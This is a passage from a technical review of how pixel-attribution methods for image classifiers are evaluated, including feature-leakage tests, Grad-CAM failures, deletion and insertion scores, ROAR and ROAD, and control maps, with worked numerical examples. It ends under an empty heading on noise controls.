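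Multiplying by the input would solve the problem here because the empty pixel is 0, but it does not in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block is full of lines.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, largely removed the leakage. After such training, the gradient maps on BlockMNIST marked only the digit. For the simpler dataset, Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier with a separate pair of units for each pixel that can contain the signal:

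f(x) = Σ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)].

For the image (1, 0, 0, 0), only the first pixel's unit is active, and the gradient map is (3, 0, 0, 0). The proof shows that this classifier's gradient always marks the right pixel, but it does not show that training produces the classifier.

A calculation shows why adversarial training might favour the conjectured classifier. Suppose five pixels can contain the signal and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.35. The attacker can flip the summing classifier's decision by lowering all five pixels, which reduces s from 1 to −0.75. The conjectured classifier's output is still 0.75 under attack, because the signal pixel contributes 0.95 and the other four subtract only 0.05 each. In an experiment with these numbers and 10,000 hidden units, the ordinary network's gradient was equal at all five pixels, while the adversarially trained network's gradient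 marked the correct one.

The theorem covers only a fully connected network and shows that one such classifier exists. For convolutional networks, the case for feature leakage depends on the BlockMNIST experiments.

### DiffROAR

For ordinary photographs, Shah and colleagues used a test called DiffROAR. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two datasets, one that kept only the top k% of pixels and one that kept only the bottom k%. They trained new networks on each. DiffROAR is the accuracy with the top pixels minus the accuracy with the bottom pixels, so a random ranking scores zero on average.

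| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | fully connected | positive | positive and higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | about zero for most k | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | negative for k below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | negative for k below 40% | positive |

Three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points at k = 20% after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

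A negative score means that a new network learns more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest, so gradient size is a poor guide to which pixels are informative. The score is weaker evidence about what the original network relied on because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the new network may learn different features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also repeat much of the same information, so a new network may learn more from pixels scattered over the whole image than from a cluster on the object.

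Adversarial training changes the network itself, and in these experiments it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

### Image grids and disconnected cells

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, placed four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and computed an attribution map for the class of one of them. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A map's localisation score is the share of its positive attribution that lies in the correct cell, so a uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1.

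The Grid Pointing Game may give a faithful map a low score, because the network processes the whole grid and all four photographs can influence the logit. In one grid with two species of dog, features of one dog raised the logit for the other, so a map that marks both dogs might be faithful.

Rao and colleagues designed a second test, DiFull. They pass each photograph in the grid through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classification layers, so the logit for one photograph cannot depend on any other. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right. A method that marks everything typical of the class will mark both, although only one can affect the logit being explained.

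An extended version, Rao, Böhle and Schiele's *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), increased the number of networks from two to seven.

| Method | Where applied | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, guided backpropagation | pixels | close to chance | near perfect |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | pixels | close to chance | near perfect |
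| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | last convolutional layer | good | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | last convolutional layer | good | marks both photographs of the class |
| RISE | pixels | poor | poor |

RISE does badly because its random masks often cover parts of several cells at once, so a pixel with no influence gets some of the credit that belongs to other pixels in the same mask.

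Grad-CAM seems far better than the gradient-based methods on the ordinary grid, but it usually explains only the layers above the last convolution, which is a much easier task than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at that layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation do not benefit in the same way. In most of the networks, global average pooling follows the last convolution and gives every position an equal share of the gradient, so these two methods cannot show where the evidence is. In VGG19, which uses max-pooling there, their maps were noisy, with a checkerboard-like pattern. At the last convolution, location information comes mainly from the activations, which the other methods multiply by the gradient.

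### Why Grad-CAM marks pixels without influence

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau reported the same kind of failure in a VGG16 that cannot use the bottom of the image. The network's last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers held all weights from the bottom nine rows to the fully connected layers at zero during training. Those nine rows correspond to 144 rows of pixels, but the receptive fields of units in the other five rows extend into this area, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows have no path to the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked version.

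Grad-CAM fails here because it gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature map has activation 2 at the top of the image and 3 at the bottom, and the logit equals the top activation. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the weight is 0.5. The Grad-CAM scores are then 1 for the top and 1.5 for the bottom, even though the bottom has no influence on the logit. HiResCAM, a related method, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives scores of 2 and 0.

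Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. They prove that if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not blank, even in the half of the image that cannot affect the output.

The images made for the trained network contain two objects of the same class, one of them in the dead zone at the bottom. Each map is treated as a vector, and the table gives the length of the dead-zone part as a percentage of the length of the whole.

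| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A uniform map would score 49, so Eigen-CAM does no better than marking everything equally. The other ratios look worse than they are because they compare vector lengths, not squared scores. At a ratio of 22.7%, the dead zone contains about 5% of the map's squared scores. Still, the correct value is zero, and Grad-CAM had passed the weight randomisation tests.

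### Could a gradient map fail in the same way?

A pure input gradient is exactly zero at any pixel with no path to the logit, because changing that pixel leaves the logit unchanged. It is also zero at a pixel with several paths whose effects cancel.

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation also give zero to pixels with no path to the logit, because they send signals back along the network's connections. But they can give a nonzero score to a pixel whose paths cancel. Suppose a pixel with value 1 feeds two identical ReLU units with readout weights 1 and −1. The logit is 0 whatever the pixel's value. The gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, but the other two methods drop the negative signal and give the pixel a score of 1.

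Rao and colleagues construct a similar case for LRP. They add two neurons that collect the activations from the disconnected cells with opposite signs, so their contributions cancel and the network's output does not change. Because the z⁺-rule ignores the negative contribution, it moves nearly all the attribution to cells that have no influence on the output. LRP with this rule had been the best method on the ordinary grids.

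The gradient gets a perfect score on DiFull automatically, because pixels outside the correct cell have no path to the output being explained and so have zero gradient. The score therefore does not show that the map is useful. Random noise confined to the correct cell would also score 1, as would the gradient of an untrained network. Rao and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient, since it does not measure whether the marks inside the correct cell are right. The guarantee of a zero gradient rarely helps in practice, because in most classifiers every pixel has some path to the output.

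### Smoothing contributions

Integrated gradients and gradient times input score poorly on ordinary grids partly because their maps contain fine-grained noise. Rao and colleagues blurred these maps with a Gaussian kernel of K by K pixels and a standard deviation of K/4. In VGG19, localisation improved as K increased. With K = 257, integrated gradients at the pixel level did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

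Blurring helps because the localisation score counts only positive values, and blurring lets nearby negative values offset them first. Suppose the correct cell contains contributions of 5 and −3, and another cell contains 4 and −5. The correct cell's share of the positive attribution is 5/9, or 0.56. Adding the contributions within each cell gives 2 and −1, so the correct cell's share becomes 1. This works for contributions because their sum over a region approximates the region's effect on the logit. For plain gradients, blurring may just cancel the positive and negative parts of each kernel copy.

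The improvement also depends on the network. In ResNet152, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it rescales activations and centres them around zero, so the sign of an activation no longer shows whether it supports a class. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring gradient times input no longer helped consistently.

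The blurred maps were also compared with Grad-CAM at the last layer. The table shows the rank correlation between the methods' localisation scores across many grids.

| Blurred map | Network | No blur | K = 33 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
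| Gradient times input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM marks disconnected cells, so agreement with it does not show that an explanation is accurate. The better localisation scores are stronger evidence that blurring helps. Blurring slightly worsens results on DiFull, where it spreads some of the attribution into neighbouring cells.

### Simulated images with controlled reasoning

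A classifier may also depend on a combination of objects. Kim and colleagues tested this case with 64-by-64-pixel images containing up to three white objects in random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4).

Each network was trained on one of seven labelling rules. Two are simple, such as "class 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. In one, the large box determines the class if the small box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. Accuracy was measured separately for every combination of objects to check that each network had learned its rule. It was at least 90% in all cases and usually close to 100%.

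A method passes if more than half of the attribution lies on the relevant objects. The gradient map, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation did worst, failing even for the simple rules. Most other methods passed on average for the simple rules, but their scores dropped when irrelevant objects were present. For the complex rules, only one method passed for every combination of objects, and only for one rule. Integrated gradients marked essentially every object, so a user could not have worked out which rule the network followed.

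However, the design puts the four weakest methods at a disadvantage. Black pixels have the value 0, so any method that multiplies by the input gives the background a score of zero. If an image contains only the two boxes and the gradient has the same size at every pixel, the large box has 2.4% (100/4,096) of the gradient map's total but 86% (100/116) of the total for gradient times input. The gradient-times-input map then passes the test for the large box without containing any information about the network.

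DeconvNet was also at a disadvantage in the main experiments because the networks had no pooling layers. Its map for a given class therefore had the same shape for every image and could not show where a randomly placed object was. The networks also downsampled with 3 by 3 kernels at stride 2, which may have added a grid pattern to all the backward maps. Feature leakage may also have lowered the gradient map's score, since an object could have appeared almost anywhere.

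Adversarial training improved the gradient map and SmoothGrad for the simple rules, in line with the results of Shah and colleagues, but every method still did worse on the complex rules than on the simple ones. Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. With these backgrounds, every method fell far below the threshold in the hardest combination of objects, even for the simple rules. This suggests that the black background had helped the stronger methods.

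The correct region also depends partly on how it is defined. If the class is 0 because a box is missing, no object in the image is the evidence. Kim and colleagues leave such cases out of the score, although real classifiers may also rely on something being absent.

### Simulated brain recordings

Researchers can use the same approach for data that are hard to interpret by eye. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated one-second, 62-channel recordings of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Convolutional networks classified the recordings by the type of a brief pulse, the frequency of a burst or the side of the brain that a signal came from. Because the recordings were simulated, the researchers knew exactly when and where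 each signal occurred.

The gradient map did well on all three tasks: locating pulses, locating bursts, and showing which channels carried the signal. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both located bursts well but were among the worst at showing the channels. Guided backpropagation also located pulses well.

When Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal randomised the labels or the weights, the gradient and guided maps stayed similar in all three tasks, and the DeconvNet maps stayed similar in the pulse and burst tasks. They conclude that the gradient map is not specific to the class or the model. Adebayo and colleagues had found the opposite for images.

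The simulation may explain part of this disagreement. Each recording contains only the signal and noise, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection to tests with handwritten digits applies here too. The similarity measure was also the absolute correlation, which stays the same when every sign in a map is reversed.

The results show that a map can highlight the right place without explaining the network, because it only has to mark whatever stands out from the noise. A test therefore needs a visible pattern that is irrelevant to the label, such as the line pattern in BlockMNIST. DeepLIFT was the best method overall because its maps were accurate and changed with the labels and weights.

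### From designed images to photographs

The BlockMNIST results come from designed data, but they are enough to refute the general claim that large gradients always mark the evidence in the image at hand. They do not measure how often gradients fail this way in an ImageNet classifier. Leakage is likely there too, because objects in photographs also appear in different places, and the DiffROAR results are consistent with this. But nobody knows the correct map for those photographs, and other causes could produce the same scores.

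Success on designed images is even harder to transfer to photographs, because the evidence in a designed image is usually a separate object with a sharp outline. A classifier of photographs may combine fur texture, ear shape and the grass behind the animal, and any one of these might be enough for the right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest treating scores on their simulated images as a rough upper bound for realistic ones. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a design can also favour some methods over others, as the black background does.

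These tests also score whole regions. A gradient map with a checkerboard pattern from the stride still gets a full score if all of it lies on the digit or in the correct cell. None of the studies varied the kernel size or stride alone, so they cannot show how much of the pattern inside a correct region comes from the filters.

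## How pixel-removal scores depend on the removed region

For ordinary photographs, researchers usually test a map by removing its highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the network's output falls. But the network responds to the hole this leaves as well as to the missing evidence. Because the map determines the hole's shape, two maps that locate the evidence equally well can get different scores.

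### Deletion, insertion and area scores

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, perturbed regions of an image one after another, starting with the most relevant. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the image after k removals and f the network's output for the explained class. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) after L steps is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed from k = 0 to L

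and averaged over many images. A larger area is better. Of the two scores introduced earlier, deletion is the average height of this curve, and insertion is the average height of the curve for restoring pixels to a blurred or empty image.

In this example, the four-pixel network has the input image (3, 1, 2, 0), the kernel (1, −1) and a class with readout weights (1, 1, 1). Gradient times input is (3, −1, 2, 0), which ranks the first pixel highest, followed by the third, fourth and second. Removing a pixel here means setting it to zero.

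| Pixel removed | Image | ReLU outputs | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | 4 |
| first | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| third | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| fourth | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| second | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The deletion score is (4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 1.6, and the AOPC is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4.

In the third row, the whole remaining logit comes from the middle unit, which was inactive for the original image. Removing the third pixel created a step from 1 to 0, and the kernel responded to it. The score therefore includes the response to an edge that the test created.

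Samek and colleagues also tested removing the least relevant regions first, which should keep the output high for as long as possible. In the example, this order gives the logits 4, 5, 5, 3 and 0, with an average of 3.4. The logit rises at first because the second pixel counted against the class. The area between the two curves, 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8, is a third way to score the map. Inserting the pixels into an all-zero image, most relevant first, gives the same logits in reverse order, so the insertion score is also 3.4.

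### Holes of equal area

An 8 by 8 block of removed pixels shares 32 pixel sides with the rest of the image, while 64 separate removed pixels share 256. The table counts the kernel positions, at stride 1, that cover both removed and intact pixels, where a filter can respond to the border of the removed region.

| Kernel | Border positions, separate pixels | Border positions, 8 × 8 block | Positions entirely inside the block |
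|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 576 | 64 | 36 |
| 7 × 7 | 3,136 | 192 | 4 |
| 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 324 | 0 |

The second column assumes that the pixels are at least one kernel width apart. For a block m pixels wide and a kernel k pixels wide, the number of border positions is 4m(k − 1), as long as m is at least k − 1.

A first-layer unit loses all its image input only if the removed block covers its whole kernel, so the block must be at least as wide as the kernel. If the block covers only part of the kernel, the unit receives a mixture of real image and artificial edge. In deeper layers, the block must cover the unit's whole receptive field, so a 9 by 9 block cannot remove all the input to a unit whose receptive field is 21 pixels wide. Removing small blocks or single pixels mostly adds edges, and the output may fall because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

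Removing the same share of the image area does not make two tests equivalent. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compare removing one pixel from a 32 by 32 image with removing a 9 by 9 block from a 224 by 224 image, because the two cover similar shares of the area (0.1% and 0.16%). But a 3 by 3 kernel fits inside the block in 49 positions and cannot fit inside a single pixel.

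Removing segments made by the SLIC algorithm can produce weaker edges, because SLIC groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and its segment borders often follow edges already in the photograph. Blurring the mask also weakens the edges. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels limits the difference between neighbouring mask values to about 4% of the full step.

The score also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) discusses three common choices. The dataset's average colour barely changes pixels that were already close to it, and a large area of one colour can preserve the outline of what it replaced. Random colours destroy more information but add even more fine detail. Blurring adds little fine detail but may leave some of the evidence in place.

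Strides can also affect the score by producing a checkerboard pattern in the map. The highest-ranked single pixels then tend to lie where many kernel copies overlap. Removing these pixels can damage the output more than removing their neighbours, so the map may score better under pixel-by-pixel removal because of its checkerboard pattern. A block wider than the stride includes pixels from every position on the grid, which largely averages out this effect.

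These counts show where a filter can respond to a hole, but not how much the response changes the output. None of the studies discussed here varied block size and kernel size together to measure that.

### Blurring a map changes its score

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, blurred the maps of two gradient-based methods and scored them again on ResNet-50. The last column shows scores from ROAD, a variant of deletion that replaces the removed pixels with values estimated from the surrounding ones.

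| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |

Blurring adds no information about the network, yet it moves SmoothGrad from far behind Grad-CAM to slightly ahead of it on ROAD. Deletion scores get worse for both methods, and the score for integrated gradients more than doubles.

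Vandersmissen and Oramas attribute this to how convolution works. A filter responds to a connected group of pixels, so inserting whole patches restores its response sooner than inserting scattered pixels. They also point out that deleting the pixels with the largest gradients makes the output collapse, much as an adversarial attack does. If so, a good deletion score for a fine-grained map may show only that removing the pixels it highlights disturbs the network efficiently.

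Gevaert and colleagues similarly found that, on most of their larger image datasets, methods with coarse maps did better on some scores and methods with fine maps did better on others. One of their scores, IROF, divides each image into about 100 segments and removes whole segments instead of pixels. A method that finds a few very sensitive pixels may do well on deletion and badly on IROF. Gevaert and colleagues hypothesize that coarse and fine maps may need different tests.

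### Segmentation, smoothing and the choice of method

Some explanation methods create their maps by removing regions of the image, so the shape of those regions affects the map. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined the components of such methods into more than 300 versions and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They scored the maps by taking the average output when the least relevant pixels were removed first and subtracting the average output when the most relevant were removed first.

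The calculations compared included RISE, LIME and SHAP. RISE averages the output over the samples that keep a segment. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs, and SHAP does too but weights the samples by a rule from game theory. The table gives average scores in percent for versions with faded mask borders.

| Segments | Scores assigned to | RISE | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | whole segments | 15.8 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
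| 7 × 7 grid | single pixels, smoothly | 17.8 | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| SLIC | whole segments | 18.0 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| SLIC | single pixels, smoothly | 18.8 | 18.2 | 18.3 |

Switching from a grid to SLIC raised the scores for whole segments by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while scores from the three calculations differed by at most 1.2 points within any row. Anyone comparing complete methods may therefore attribute an advantage to the calculation when it comes from the segments.

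But the calculation can matter when there are few samples. With only 50 random samples, RISE scored 16.0, while LIME and SHAP scored 6.8. A linear model of 49 segments has 50 unknowns, so 50 samples provide no extra data to average out errors. With thousands of samples, the difference nearly disappeared.

Smooth maps may also score better partly because of how the test removes pixels. If all pixels in a segment have the same score, the test removes them in arbitrary order. In a smooth map, the centre of a segment scores higher than its border, so the removed region grows outwards from the centre as a compact patch.

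### Removal followed by retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to stop the unnatural look of the altered images from affecting the score. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen images with missing pixels throughout its training, a fall in accuracy should mean that information was lost. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each explanation method and each level of removal.

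ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, not what the original network used. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map marks the first pixel, but a network retrained without it can use the second and be just as accurate, so the map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they wanted to evaluate explanations of a particular network. The DiffROAR test described earlier has the same limitation.

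The shape of the removed region also affects the score. In a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed, when those pixels were selected by guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. Removing pixels selected by Grad-CAM lowered accuracy sooner. The paper's own maps scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM's before smoothing and about the same afterwards. A retrained network can infer the values of scattered missing pixels from their intact neighbours, which it cannot do for a solid patch.

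*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) shows that the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a horse and the test fills those pixels with one colour, the horse is still visible as a silhouette. A retrained network can then identify the class from the mask's shape, so the removal seems to have destroyed less information than it did.

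Rong and colleagues make the mask hard to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If the neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together. In the row (3, ?, ?, 0) with equal weights, the equations x = (3 + y)/2 and y = (x + 0)/2 give x = 2 and y = 1, so the values fall evenly from 3 to 0. They trained a second network to detect the filled pixels and found that detection was much harder than with a constant fill. Scores with and without retraining then agreed well enough for them to drop the retraining from their final measure, the ROAD score.

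The smooth fill restores a single missing pixel between intact neighbours to nearly its old value, so removing the pixels marked by a sparse map appears to remove nothing important. This probably explains why blurring improved SmoothGrad's ROAD score so much. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

### Adversarial changes in place of removal

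*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) proposes a test that removes no pixels. The test changes every pixel value in the image by 1, using the attack from the same team's Top-GAP study, and then undoes the change pixel by pixel, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest. The faster the class probability recovers, the better the score.

Across 15 combinations of dataset and network, this test ranked explanation methods more consistently than deletion or insertion did. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between combinations was 0.47, compared with 0.43 for insertion into a blurred image and 0.24 for deletion. It was also the only test that always placed random maps last. SmoothGrad came first and the plain gradient map second.

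That ranking follows largely from the test's design. This attack damages each pixel roughly in proportion to the absolute gradient there, so the best possible pixel order is the one given by the gradient map. The test is based on the assumption that a good explanation marks the pixels where a tiny change matters most.

Changing the assumption about how pixels are altered can reverse the ranking. For example, a logit could be 10 times the first pixel plus 2 times the second, with pixel values of 0.1 and 0.9. A map that ranks the first pixel higher does better on the adversarial test, because the gradient is 10 for that pixel and 2 for the second. A map that ranks the second pixel higher does better when pixels are set to zero, because removing the second lowers the logit by 1.8 and removing the first lowers it by 1.

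Nieradzik and colleagues also argue that their images stay close to natural ones because the histogram of pixel values hardly changes. But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, and the attack arranges its changes to mislead the network. They also argue that the probability recovered in 97% of steps, while in deletion it fell in only 65%. For tiny changes, this follows from the same link to the gradient. A rise during deletion also doesn't prove that the image has become unnatural. In the four-pixel example, removing the second pixel raises the logit because that pixel was evidence against the class.

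The test also works only when the attack succeeds, so Nieradzik and colleagues skip images where it fails. They acknowledge that the test cannot evaluate a decision that depends on an object being absent.

### Statistical reliability

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether removal scores are stable. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time.

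When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if the fill was the average colour, but SHAP scored best if the fill was random. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the order of the methods was roughly reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scoring best and gradient times input worst. The edge detector scored well without using the network because it ranks flat areas lowest, and filling a flat area with one colour removes little information.

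They then measured how consistently each score ranked the methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means it is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. With a random fill and no edge detector, no value exceeded 0.28.

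The averages over 10,000 images were still precise, with very narrow confidence intervals. But because α was low, the method with the better average often has the worse map for a particular photograph. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one dataset, and presented their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. However, Gevaert and colleagues also found low values of α for most scores on eight datasets, and the values differed between datasets.

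### Do the scores agree?

Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most of the scores they compared. Correlations were higher between versions of the same score that differed only in the fill used to replace removed pixels. On ImageNet, the correlation between deletion with the average colour and deletion with random colours was 0.85. They conclude that one fill is usually enough, but the correlation for insertion was only 0.54, which is too low to treat the fills as interchangeable.

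Vandersmissen and Oramas report that removing single pixels and removing 9 by 9 blocks gave similar results, with correlations of 0.87 for insertion and 0.89 for deletion. Insertion and deletion scores correlated negatively with each other, between −0.64 and −0.72, after they reversed one scale so that higher meant better on both. They infer that the two scores are based on opposite ideas of what makes a good explanation.

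These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare photographs within one explanation method. If the network is very confident about a photograph, both curves tend to be high, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion. That alone would produce a negative correlation, even if the maps were equally good for every photograph. The same effect can inflate the agreement between pixel and block scores. The blurring experiment is better evidence that insertion and deletion conflict, because it changes only the map, and for both methods insertion improved while deletion got worse.

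### Definitions in current use

Recent papers still use these scores, but they remove different things under the same names. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) keeps the AOPC of Samek and colleagues but makes the replacement values part of the score's definition. It averages the drop in output over values drawn from a stated distribution, so changing the distribution changes the score.

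Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each image into 64 segments and compute insertion and deletion scores one segment at a time. In a 224 by 224 image, a segment has about the area of a 28 by 28 block. Removing a segment blanks out many first-layer units, but the scores cannot detect a checkerboard pattern inside a segment.

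One method searches for image segments that produce a high output when the rest of the image is masked. Insertion measures nearly the same quantity, so a high insertion score shows mainly that the search worked. On photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, the best version of the method had a better insertion score than an ordinary greedy search (0.848 versus 0.841) but a worse deletion score (0.142 versus 0.130).

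The order of removal can be unclear. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed and call this the standard protocol. They describe removing the most salient pixels first but treat high accuracy as a success, which makes sense only if the least salient pixels are removed first. They also report that accuracy can rise when a few irrelevant pixels are removed.

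Papers also differ in whether f is a logit (Gevaert and colleagues) or a probability (Tomsett and colleagues). The explained class's probability can fall because another class's logit has risen, even if its own logit is unchanged.

### A good score without class information

In ResNet50 experiments by Muzellec and colleagues, guided backpropagation had a better combined insertion and deletion score than the gradient map. Yet Gevaert and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps failed the weight randomisation test on all eight datasets they used. Both results are possible because removal tests usually score only the class the network predicts.

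Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog. The "cat" logit is 4 and depends only on the cat, and the "dog" logit is 3 and depends only on the dog. A map that ignores the class ranks the cat first, the dog second and the background last, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

| Class | Logit after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Deletion score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
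| Dog | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If the network predicts "cat", the usual test computes only the first row and gives the map a perfect score. In a photo of one cat, scoring a second cat breed might not reveal the problem either, because removing the animal lowers both logits.

Guided maps also tend to mark the object's edges, and breaking up those edges harms the predictions of a network that was not trained on images with such gaps. This may be why guided backpropagation did well in the tests by Muzellec and colleagues but poorly in the CIFAR-10 experiment with retraining, where the new networks could learn to classify images despite the gaps.

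## Controls for filter effects when comparing explanation methods

A removal score combines the effect of lost evidence with side effects, such as new edges and broken outlines. Researchers can estimate the side effects by putting a control map through the same test. A good control shares an artefact with the tested map but lacks the evidence that the map is supposed to show. The tested map's gain over the control is the part of its score that this artefact does not explain.

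No single control covers every artefact. The table lists four control maps and three ways to keep a comparison between methods fair.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Noise map with the same smoothness | damage due to the shape and texture of the holes | maps that merely trace the edges in the photograph |
| Edge map | damage due to broken outlines | grids from strides and pooling |
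| Map from an untrained copy of the network | patterns that the architecture produces without learning | patterns from trained filters that are the same for every class |
| Map for another class | anything that is the same for both classes | noise that changes with the class |
| Equal smoothing of all methods | an advantage due to blur alone | artefacts coarser than the blur |
| Comparison at the same layer | an advantage from explaining only the top of the network | patterns from the layers below |
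| Several sizes of removed block | scores that depend on small holes | edge effects in deeper layers with large receptive fields |

### Random pixels and edges

A random ranking of pixels is the simplest control, and common methods do not always beat it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues applied their retraining test to a random ranking and to one from a Sobel filter, an edge detector, on three sets of photographs. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did worse than the random ranking at every level of pixel removal, and no better than the edge detector. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Squaring their scores before ranking moved them slightly above random. Squaring changes a ranking only by moving pixels with strongly negative scores up, so part of the failure came from ranking those pixels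 low.

Random pixels can also be too hard a control for a smooth map, because removing them leaves holes all over the image. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, removed up to 20% of the pixels from photographs and measured the area by which VGG-16's class logit fell, where larger is better. Random pixels scored 1.59 and the true object region, used as a map, scored 1.05, so a map can find the object and still score lower than random pixels.

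Explanation methods sometimes score no better than random because of a flaw in the test. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested six methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they filled the removed patches with a black far outside the normal range, removing random patches gave a deletion score of 0.355 (lower is better), and the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they made the transformer ignore the removed patches instead, random removal scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also reports that common removal tests often fail to separate real maps from random ones.

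### Noise with the same smoothness

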